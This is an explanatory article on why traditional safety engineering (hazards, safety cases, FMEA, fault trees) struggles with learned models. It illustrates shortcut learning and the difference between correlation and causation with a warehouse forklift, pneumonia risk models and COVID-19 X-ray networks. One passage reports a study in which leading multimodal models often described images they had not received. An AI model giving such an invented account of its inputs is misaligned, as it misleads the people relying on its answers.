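# Causal and correlation-based safety arguments: why traditional safety engineering struggles with learned systems

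## Safety engineering and learned models: the background

Safety engineering is the discipline that keeps machines, vehicles and industrial plants from injuring people. Engineers ask how a design could fail dangerously, then remove or block each path to failure they find. A brake line can corrode, a relay can stick, and a programmer can misread a requirement, so engineers can add a second brake line, a monitor or a review. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data instead of from written rules. Engineers often cannot usefully answer how such a model could fail dangerously. They may see that a neural network failed to recognise a worker in a photograph but not know why, or which other workers it would miss. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that established practice requires near-complete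 understanding of how a critical system works, whereas developers arrive at a learned model by experiment and its inner workings stay opaque.

### Hazards, faults and failures

In a hypothetical warehouse where driverless forklifts share the floor with people, the harm to avoid is injury. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also counts damage to property and the environment as harm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a forklift moving towards a person without braking. Not every hazard ends in an accident, since the person may step aside. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, therefore treats a hazard as necessary but not sufficient for an accident.

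Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so slowing forklifts down can lower risk even if the number of collisions stays the same. No machine has zero risk, so engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle on a tolerable level. A system counts as safe when its risk is below that level. The tolerable level varies with the setting, and people accept more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying passengers.

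Many safety analyses use the definitions of fault, error and failure from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error, an error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Suppose a programmer enters a forklift's braking distance for heavy loads in metres where the control software expects feet. This fault lies dormant while the forklift carries light loads. When the forklift carries a heavy pallet, the software uses about a third of the true distance, which is an error. If somebody then walks into the aisle, the forklift brakes too late, which is a failure. On most trips the error causes no failure because nobody walks into the aisle.

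A system can also meet its specification and still fail because the specification described the task badly. For example, a forklift required to stop for anyone standing or walking may hit somebody lying on the floor.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of fault by their origin and treat them differently. Parts wear out, causing what Ron Bell, a former chair of the international working group on functional safety, calls random hardware failures. Engineers cannot predict when a particular relay will stick, but they can measure the rate at which relays of that type stick. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification or design that is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions occurs. Software does not wear out, so its faults are systematic. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes the two by predictability.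 According to a clause reproduced in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict failure rates due to wear with reasonable accuracy but cannot do the same for systematic failures.

Duplicating a component helps against random failures but not against systematic ones. If wear makes one sensor channel fail on one occasion in a thousand, two independent channels fail together on one in a million. If both channels follow the same mistaken specification, they fail on the same occasion, so the second gives no protection. Some designers therefore build the second channel with a different technology or programming language, though Bell reports doubts about this remedy for software, where most mistakes lie in the specification. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, an article from the safety consultancy exida, standards writers saw no need to count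 systematic failures because they assumed that a design change would permanently remove the fault. A design change can do this only if someone can find the fault.

Reliability, meaning how consistently a part does what its specification requires, is different from safety. The Carnegie Mellon chapter gives an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer.

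### The safety case

Engineers use a safety case to explain why they believe a system is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". The claim states a property of the system, the evidence consists of observations, measurements and analyses, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

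Hawkins works through the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and each term in it must be defined. "The pump" means the device described in a particular design document, "routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The claim then divides into smaller claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, which divide again until evidence can support each one directly.

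Under Hawkins's rule, the core safety argument includes only items with a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. Reasons for trusting that argument, such as the competence of the staff or the integrity of the analysis tools, go into a separate confidence argument. A learned model does not fit this scheme well, because an accuracy figure for a neural network is evidence of how often the network errs but does not identify any link in the chain that leads to an injury.

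The reasoning in safety cases is mostly inductive, so the evidence makes a claim probable rather than certain, and a poor case can look complete. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. Leveson has argued that a team that starts by presuming that a system is safe will seek out supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. Hawkins accepts this criticism and responds with a procedure in which developers look for challenges to each claim as they write it.

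### How developers train and test a model

A conventional programmer writes down what the software should do, whereas the developers of a learned model start from examples. For a person detector, they collect thousands of photographs, and annotators draw a box around each person. The developers also choose a loss function, a formula that expresses as one number how wrong the model's answers are on these examples, counting missed people, wrong labels and misplaced boxes. A training algorithm then reduces the loss by adjusting the network's weights, which number in the millions or billions in a large network. Nobody writes a rule for what a person looks like. Engineers can tell that the network extracts informative features from the images, but the National Academies committee reports that engineers have difficulty determining what those features are, and so cannot inspect the network for gaps.

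A low training loss may mean only that the weights fit the training photographs. Developers therefore keep some labelled data out of training and measure the model's errors on this held-out set. For safety-critical work, the National Academies committee wants a separate team to collect the verification data. It also points out that the training examples take the place of a conventional component's written specification. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input.

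Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the measured failure rate as a simple fraction:

measured failure rate = (test inputs on which the model violates its safety requirement) ÷ (all test inputs that satisfy the stated operating assumptions)

A failure rate measured on a test set gives every input the same weight. The failure rate in operation depends on how likely each input is there, and nobody knows those probabilities exactly for a complex environment. Suppose a test set holds 9,000 pictures of people standing, of which the model misses 9, and 1,000 of people crouching, of which it misses 50. The measured failure rate is 0.59 percent. In a warehouse where half of the people in view are crouching at low shelves, the same model misses 2.55 percent. Engineers can measure how often a relay sticks under given working conditions by testing the relay,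 but a model's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs as much as on the model.

Any use of the test result therefore assumes that the inputs in operation will resemble the test data. The National Academies committee says that traditional machine learning assumes a single, unchanging distribution of inputs, and warns that the algorithms break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". For example, a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas, because cases that were rare in the training data have become common.

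Conventional safety cases also assume that a system will operate in conditions like those its designers considered. For a mechanical or optical device, engineers can often state those conditions as ranges of temperature, distance or load, and check them. For a model that takes images as input, it is hard even to define which inputs the training data cover, because almost every photograph differs greatly from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

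Safety engineers also aim for much lower error rates than machine-learning researchers do. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety-critical systems call for an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because researchers usually count errors per test example and aviation engineers count critical failures per hour, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain. Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, describes the same divide as one between average-case and worst-case accuracy.

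### Two ways to stop a forklift

A hypothetical warehouse can equip its forklifts in two ways. Version A has a laser scanner and stops for any object within a set distance. Version B has a camera and a neural network and stops only for people. Engineers use the term "demand" for an occasion when a safety function is needed, which here means each time a person is in the path of a moving forklift. The fleet meets 1,000 demands a day, and the target is at most one failure to stop per million demands. At exactly that rate, there would be one failure every 1,000 days on average, or about every two years and nine months. A fleet that stopped on 99.9 percent of demands would fail once a day on average.

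These are failures per demand, and an error rate per picture can't be converted directly into a rate per demand. The camera takes many pictures as a person approaches, and one miss among them may not matter. But an odd posture or bad light can persist from one picture to the next, so the warehouse can't treat the misses as independent and multiply their probabilities.

Both versions have real counterparts. ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks. Trucks that rely on a contact bumper have to move slowly enough to stop after touching something. Laser scanners detect people and obstructions well ahead and so permit much higher speeds, according to *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, a guide from the scanner manufacturer SICK. Simple shapes can serve as test objects for equipment that reacts to any obstacle.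 NIST, the US standards institute, describes the two test pieces in a pair of older standards for driverless trucks: a cylinder 200 mm across and 600 mm long lying in the truck's path, and an upright one 70 mm across and 400 mm high.

Version A is simple, but it stops for a stray pallet as it would for a person. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues write that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, and they see AI-based perception as a promising remedy. Their institute, Fraunhofer IKS in Germany, has worked on a prototype camera system that distinguishes people from other moving objects, such as automated vehicles. *Dependable Person Detection*, the institute's summary of its own work, reports that AI detectors are very accurate but can perform worse or fail completely when something hides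 part of a person or the person's posture is unusual.

For Version B, engineers also need a definition of "person" that they can test against. Burton shows that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves a lot open. Its writers have to decide which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many consecutive misses it can tolerate before it acts unsafely. In the warehouse, they would have to decide whether a mechanic's legs sticking out from under a shelf count as a person, and whether a worker whose upper body is hidden behind a large box counts.

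## What separates a cause from a correlation

Most people on a warehouse floor wear high-visibility vests, so a network trained on pictures from that floor can find people by finding vests. Such a network will score well on similar pictures but miss a visitor without a vest. An engineer might complain that the network has learned a correlation instead of a cause. That complaint can mean several things, which call for different remedies.

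### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Suppose a warehouse has fitted flashing beacons to some of its forklifts, and it records near misses between forklifts and pedestrians on every shift.

Association concerns which things occur together. The notation is P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X holds. For example, an analyst can calculate directly from the log how often forklifts with beacons have near misses.

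Intervention is about the effect of changing something, such as how often forklifts would have near misses if the warehouse fitted beacons to all of them. It is written P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone sets X, regardless of what would normally have determined X.

A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. For example, if a forklift without a beacon nearly hit someone, would a beacon have prevented the near miss? One common notation is P(Y_x′ | X = x, Y = y), the probability of Y if X had been x′, given that X was in fact x and Y was y.

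Association and intervention can give opposite answers because of confounding. A confounder is a factor that influences both X and Y, so that they vary together for reasons other than any effect of X on Y. Suppose managers put most of the beacons on trucks in busy aisles, where near misses are common anyway. Half of all shifts are in busy aisles, and the log shows these rates:

| Aisle | Shifts with a beacon | Near-miss rate with a beacon | Near-miss rate without |
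|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Quiet | 10% | 1% | 2% |

In each type of aisle, the rate with a beacon is half the rate without one. Over all shifts together, however, trucks with beacons have near misses on 9.1 percent of shifts (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1), and trucks without them on only 3.8 percent (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2). A manager who saw only these totals might remove the beacons. To estimate the effect of fitting them, an analyst weights each type of aisle by its share of all shifts:

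P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Z is the type of aisle. The formula gives a near-miss rate of 5.5 percent if every truck has a beacon and 11 percent if none has. These estimates are correct only if Z covers all the confounding. If managers also favoured inexperienced drivers when they handed out beacons, the estimates would be wrong, and nobody could tell from the log unless it recorded experience. Assigning beacons at random avoids the problem, because which trucks get them then doesn't depend on the aisle or the driver.

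Even a lottery does not settle the counterfactual. Suppose it produces the same two rates, 5.5 percent with beacons and 11 percent without. If beacons only prevent near misses, a beacon would have prevented half of those that happened without one. But if beacons also startle some people into a truck's path, they must prevent more than half to produce the same rates. The experiment is compatible with beacons preventing anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of those near misses, and narrowing that range requires knowing how beacons affect people.

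### A detector that finds vests

Suppose that in the warehouse's data, 95 percent of people wear a high-visibility vest, and 2 percent of other objects, such as racks, have one hung on them. A crude detector reports a person if and only if it finds a vest. On a test set of 5,000 people and 5,000 other objects, it finds 4,750 of the people and correctly passes over 4,900 of the objects, for an accuracy of 96.5 percent. If a group of visitors then arrives and only 40 percent of them wear vests, the detector misses the other 60 percent. A detector that relied on body shape could have the same test score and find nearly all of the visitors.

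Vests are associated with people in the test set, where 97.9 percent of objects with a vest (4,750 out of 4,850) are people. If someone instead hangs vests on objects picked at random from the test set, each has a 50 percent chance of being a person, because adding a vest does not change what an object is. The crude detector nevertheless reports a person every time, because the vest determines its output.

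Engineers can expose this by intervening on the test pictures, digitally replacing each vest with an ordinary jacket and leaving everything else unchanged. The crude detector finds all the people in vests before the edit and none of them afterwards, whereas the results of a detector that used body shape would hardly change. Comparing unedited pictures of people with and without vests would be weaker evidence, since the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, the people without vests may be visitors who stay near the entrance, where the light is bad. But editing can leave traces that disturb a network. Engineers can check for this by making edits of the same size elsewhere in the picture.

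A reflective vest is a shortcut for detecting people: a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere. Some engineers choose such a cue deliberately. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard vehicle that used lidar, a laser ranging sensor, to find the reflective strips on workers' vests. The method worked well within four metres, but its developers worried that the strips might be covered or reflect too little, and that some people might not wear a vest. They proposed adding other detection methods. They also proposed controlling access to the orchard and setting rules for people working around the vehicle, which would make the vest a more dependable cue without changing the detector.

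Reflective clothing helps human drivers see people at night, but it can have the opposite effect on a detector. Automotive Dive reports that the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested automatic emergency braking on three 2023-model cars with pedestrians in different clothing, and that reflective strips hindered the systems in some of them.

### Three questions inside the word "causal"

An engineer who asks for a causal understanding of a detector may want to know whether its cue is reliably linked to the thing it should detect. The cue does not have to cause that thing. A body's outline in a picture is an effect of somebody standing there, and it is a good cue because people have the same basic shape in every warehouse. The link between vests and people depends on a site rule that people wear them, and it weakens wherever nobody enforces that rule.

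The engineer may instead be asking which internal computation produced the output. In this sense, a neural network's behaviour has a complete causal account, because anyone with the weights and the picture can recompute every intermediate number and change any of them to see what follows. But in a network with 50 million weights, the full list of multiplications does not show which other people the network will miss, so safety engineers still lack an account they can understand and use.

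After an accident, investigators usually ask what change would have prevented that particular failure. Suppose a forklift with the crude detector hits a visitor in a grey coat. The forklift would have stopped if the visitor had worn a vest. It would also have stopped if the warehouse had fitted a laser scanner that stops the truck for any object. Both statements can be true, and investigators can establish the second without knowing anything about how the detector works.

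Answering one of these questions may leave the others open, as the two best-known medical examples show. In one, doctors could read the model's calculation but still had to work out what its pattern meant. In the other, researchers had to run experiments to find the cues the models used.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses some of its data. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who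 died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

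In Pearl's notation, the models had estimated P(death | asthma) under the care that asthmatic patients usually received. The decision about admission depends on P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), for which the records held little evidence because doctors seldom sent such patients home. The asthma pattern is not strictly a case of confounding, because intensive care was a consequence of the patients' asthma rather than a common cause of asthma and survival. The models' estimate was correct for past care, but using it to decide on new care was dangerous.

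The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they still kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial because they could not tell what other such patterns the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

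For their reanalysis, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent had died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model adds up separate contributions to the risk:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and b is a constant. Each curve f_j gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each f_ij gives that of a pair of features. Doctors can look at every curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It had learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

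People can understand which computation produced this model's output, but that does not show whether the cues are dependable. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves causally. If someone added or removed features and retrained the model, the remaining curves would change. The asthma curve also cannot tell a doctor the risk to an asthmatic patient treated at home, which is the number the doctor needs. A medical expert has to recognise the curve as dangerous and either delete it or redraw it from other knowledge.

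### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported neural networks that recognised the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) rebuilt such networks to find out which cues they used.

The problem began with the training data, because developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues built such a dataset, with 408 positive X-rays from a collection of published figures and web images, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. In such a dataset, any consistent difference between the sources, such as the exposure, the position of the patient or the lettering on the image, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. *Mitigating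 Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcut learning as capturing correlations that confounders induce, and here the confounder was the source of the image.

DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, from hospitals in one region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer such differences. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset used for training, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over chance.

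The researchers tested some other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same gap, which counts against the idea that the networks were just too complex. The gap also remained when the team counted hospital images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This makes it less likely that the gap arose because the published figures showed more obvious disease than ordinary hospital images.

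They then intervened on the images, much as an engineer might edit out a vest. X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between sources. They swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half for the negative image, but fell only slightly for the positive image, staying near 99 percent, so other cues also affected the result. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps changed the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four changed the negative image's score as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the score.

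Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even at unfamiliar hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

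DeGrave and Janizek recommended collecting both positive and negative images from every participating hospital, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Later work also supports paying attention to how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detective" networks that each test for one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, that shortcut is present. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists. They found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though these detectives cannot rule out other kinds of shortcuts.

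### Whether current models still use shortcuts

The pneumonia data are from the 1990s and the COVID-19 networks from 2020. Many newer systems are multimodal models, which take in images and text and train on far more data. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find shortcuts, even though more varied data might be expected to weaken accidental links.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers asked OpenFlamingo, a family of open multimodal models, whether skin lesions were malignant. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, so ink predicts cancer in collections of medical photographs. When the researchers added ink-like dots to generated pictures of skin, one of the models rated malignancy as more likely. With example cases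 in the prompt, the dots still affected its ratings on darker skin but no longer did on lighter skin. Another model in the family gave lower probabilities of malignancy for pictures of faces and scalps than for plain skin, which could lead to missed cancers in those areas.

Janizek and colleagues also showed why an audit has to test a feature's effects. They trained models on artificial images in which a misleading feature was paired with one answer, then audited them on images in which it was paired with the opposite answer. An audit that only correlated features with the model's outputs identified the direction of the misleading feature's effect in 18 percent of 60 runs. Their method, which measures how the output responds to changes in the network's internal values, was right in 92 percent. It did poorly on features involving position in the image, and it requires access to a model's internals,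 which companies seldom give to outsiders.

Other evidence is weaker. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a network that looks for drains will recognise patients who already have treatment. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, but they saw signs of a drain shortcut in how the model's confidence developed from layer to layer. However, when they checked five of the images labelled as having no drain, three contained one. With labels that unreliable, the small gap and the signs of a shortcut are both weak evidence.

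*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with the images, and they often described images they had not received. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. These results show that models can get answers from the wording and other patterns in a benchmark, but they do not show how much a model uses an image when it has one.

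Newer models have replaced the four that Asadi and colleagues tested, and some visual skills have improved. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that only the most recent leading models do well on most of its tasks, which involve judging whether medical images line up. Even these models reached at most 75 percent accuracy when the images were shown as contours. High accuracy on such tasks is evidence of visual ability, but it doesn't show which cue a model used to reach its answer.

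*MVI-Bench* (2025) pairs normal images with misleading ones to show what changes when the misleading element appears. The paper says that shortcuts remain hard to remove when training supplies only the right answers and not the reasons for them. *SPELUNKA* (2026) also says that vision-language models are still prone to spurious correlations. None of these studies edited a suspected cue in images given to the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so it is less certain how widespread the problem is in those models than that it persists in open and medical ones.

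### When prediction is enough

A detector arguably only has to predict. Sailors can rely on a falling barometer to warn them of a storm without understanding the weather, even though the barometer does not cause the storm. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the related claim that models built on causes hold up better in new settings. For each of 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they trained some models on every available feature and others only on features that influence the outcome. The models with all the features were more accurate on every task, both in the original setting and in new ones. The models restricted to causes also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new setting.

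*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) offers the explanation that features that do not cause an outcome can still have a stable relation to it, so a model that leaves them out loses useful information. Some of the causal features that Nastl and Hardt chose also changed their relation to the outcome between settings. Research on clinical models is more favourable to causal selection. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) reports that choosing predictors by their causal relation to the outcome helps a model generalise, partly because it makes picking variables that differ between settings less likely. One approach in the review allows both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors, while another allows only causes.

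The disagreement matters less for a person detector, because every useful cue in a picture is an effect of the person being there. The detector needs a cue whose relation to people stays the same. Nastl and Hardt also measured accuracy over whole populations, but a safety engineer has to look at smaller groups. Adding the vest as a cue may raise a detector's average accuracy at most warehouses and still make it miss more visitors.

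Prediction without causal knowledge is enough when the relation between cue and outcome is the same in operation as in the data, and nobody acts on the prediction in a way that changes that relation. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care that hospitals normally give. The model needs repair before it is used for treatment decisions. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because the model rated them as low-risk, they would lose the intensive care that had made the rating correct.

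The second condition can fail in the same way in the forklift example. A manager who trusts the crude detector may decide that vests are no longer necessary, since the trucks now stop for people. Once workers stop wearing vests, the detector no longer finds them. No test on the original pictures could have revealed this problem, because the pictures came from a warehouse that enforced the vest rule.

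Judging whether a relation will stay stable therefore takes some knowledge of what produces it. DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial plants, similarly wants engineering models to combine data with causal knowledge. It argues that data can reveal patterns that are hard to derive from physics, but that understanding the effect of a change to a system requires a causal model. An earlier DNV position paper (2018) adds that engineers do not want to learn only from failures they have observed, and that causal and physical knowledge lets them study a severe accident before it has happened.

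## How conventional safety arguments trace the causes of failure

Engineers who know how a machine works can work out how an accident could happen before it does. They can suppose that a part has failed and follow the effects forward, or start from the accident and work back to whatever could produce it. Version A of the forklift, which stops for any object that its laser scanner finds within a set distance, is simple enough to show both methods.

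### From a part to its effects

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start by listing the ways each part of a system can fail, called its failure modes, and then work out how each failure would affect the whole system. For example, a forklift's scanner might go dead, or its signal might freeze. A dead scanner is harmless if the controller stops the truck whenever the signal disappears. A frozen signal is more dangerous, because the controller keeps receiving the last reading, which may show an empty aisle. Engineers can guard against this by having the scanner number its readings and the controller stop the truck if the numbers stop rising.

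In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) analyze a system of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If any failure of either amplifier disabled the system, the chance of system failure would be about 2 in 1,000. But 90 percent of amplifier failures are open circuits, which leave the other amplifier able to keep the system running. Another 5 percent are short circuits, which disable the whole system. The last 5 percent cover 28 other modes, which the manual cautiously assumes also disable it. Only a tenth of amplifier failures therefore count, so knowing how the amplifiers fail lowers the estimate to about 2 in 10,000 without any change to the amplifiers themselves.

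FMEA deals with one fault at a time, so this estimate leaves out the case where both amplifiers fail open together. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that a team can slip into filling out forms instead of analysing the system, and that no single analyst can survey all the faults of a complex system.

### From a hazard to its causes

Fault tree analysis works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used it in 1962 on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to Rausand (2005). Analysts choose an undesired event, called the top event, and ask what could directly cause it. They ask the same about each cause until they reach basic events, such as a stuck valve, for which they have failure data. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to produce the event above, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur.

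For version A, the top event is that the truck fails to stop for a person in its path. Suppose the truck has two independent brake channels, either of which can stop it alone. An OR gate under the top event has three inputs: the scanner fails, the controller fails, or the brakes fail. The brake failure has an AND gate under it because both channels have to fail.

The analysts then look for the minimal cut sets, of which this tree has three. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that produces the top event, where if any one of them were prevented, the remaining events would not be enough to produce it. The failure probabilities below are invented, but engineers would normally take them from records of similar parts.

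| Minimal cut set | Probability per demand | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner fails | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 53% |
| Controller fails | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 13% |
| Brake channel 1 and brake channel 2 both fail | (5 × 10⁻⁴) × (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 33% |

The total is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per demand, which is within the target of one failure per million demands. With 1,000 demands a day, the fleet would fail to stop about once every three years and eight months. Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together, but the difference is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

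The table also shows which improvements would help most. Halving the scanner's failure rate would reduce the total to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas halving the controller's would reduce it only to 7 × 10⁻⁷. Each brake channel is more than 1,000 times as likely to fail as the scanner, yet the brakes contribute less to the total because both channels would have to fail.

That last result depends heavily on the channels being independent. A bad batch of brake fluid, for example, could disable both. The total is only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ below the target, which is 1/2,000 of a single channel's failure probability, so the truck would miss its target if more than about one in 2,000 channel failures came from a cause that also disabled the other channel. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to be suspicious of any cut set made up of identical parts, since one manufacturing defect could undo the redundancy.

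A fault tree also contains only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. If nobody thinks of a loose sheet of plastic wrap dragging the scanner's mounting out of line, the total is still 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the arithmetic doesn't show that a fault is missing. NASA turned away from such calculations for a different reason. Early in the Apollo project, a calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The agency then relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

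### How software enters the argument

The controller's figure of 1 × 10⁻⁷ covers its hardware but not the program it runs. Programs do not wear out, so engineers cannot derive the program's failure rate from records of worn parts. Instead, they argue that the program contains no fault that could lead to a hazard.

Engineers start with the hazard and ask how the software could contribute to it. In the forklift, the program might ignore a valid scanner reading or react to it too slowly. They write a safety requirement for each possibility, for example that the controller must command full braking within 50 milliseconds of a reading inside the stopping distance. They then trace each requirement through the design to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check them. They must also account for code that no requirement calls for. For example, a team may install an entire software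 library when it wants only the trigonometric functions. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the team must then show that the rest of the library has no unacceptable effect.

Reviewers read the requirements, design and code for mistakes. Testers run the program and measure coverage, the share of its statements or branches that the tests have executed. Full coverage does not rule out faults, because a branch that works when the truck is moving slowly may still fail when it is moving fast.

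The standards call for more of this work where more depends on the software, and they express the difference as integrity or assurance levels. IEC 61508, the general standard, bases the level on how much risk reduction the software must provide. The aviation standard DO-178B puts more weight on how severe a failure would be, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, also takes into account whether the vehicle would remain controllable.

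In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly find the same few principles despite these differences, and call them "4+1". Most of their examples are accidents or near-accidents.

Principle 1 is that software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, read one keystroke as several, so a rate entered as 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. A general requirement that the software be correct can miss this problem, so engineers have to name the dangerous behaviour.

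Principle 2 is that the intent of a requirement must survive as engineers break it down into details. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had a sound aim, to stop anyone from deploying the spoilers or thrust reversers in the air. The detailed requirements allowed the spoilers to deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers required the weight condition. The aircraft touched down leaning to one side and its wheels slid on the wet runway, so neither condition held, and the software blocked deployment as its detailed requirements specified. The aircraft ran into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

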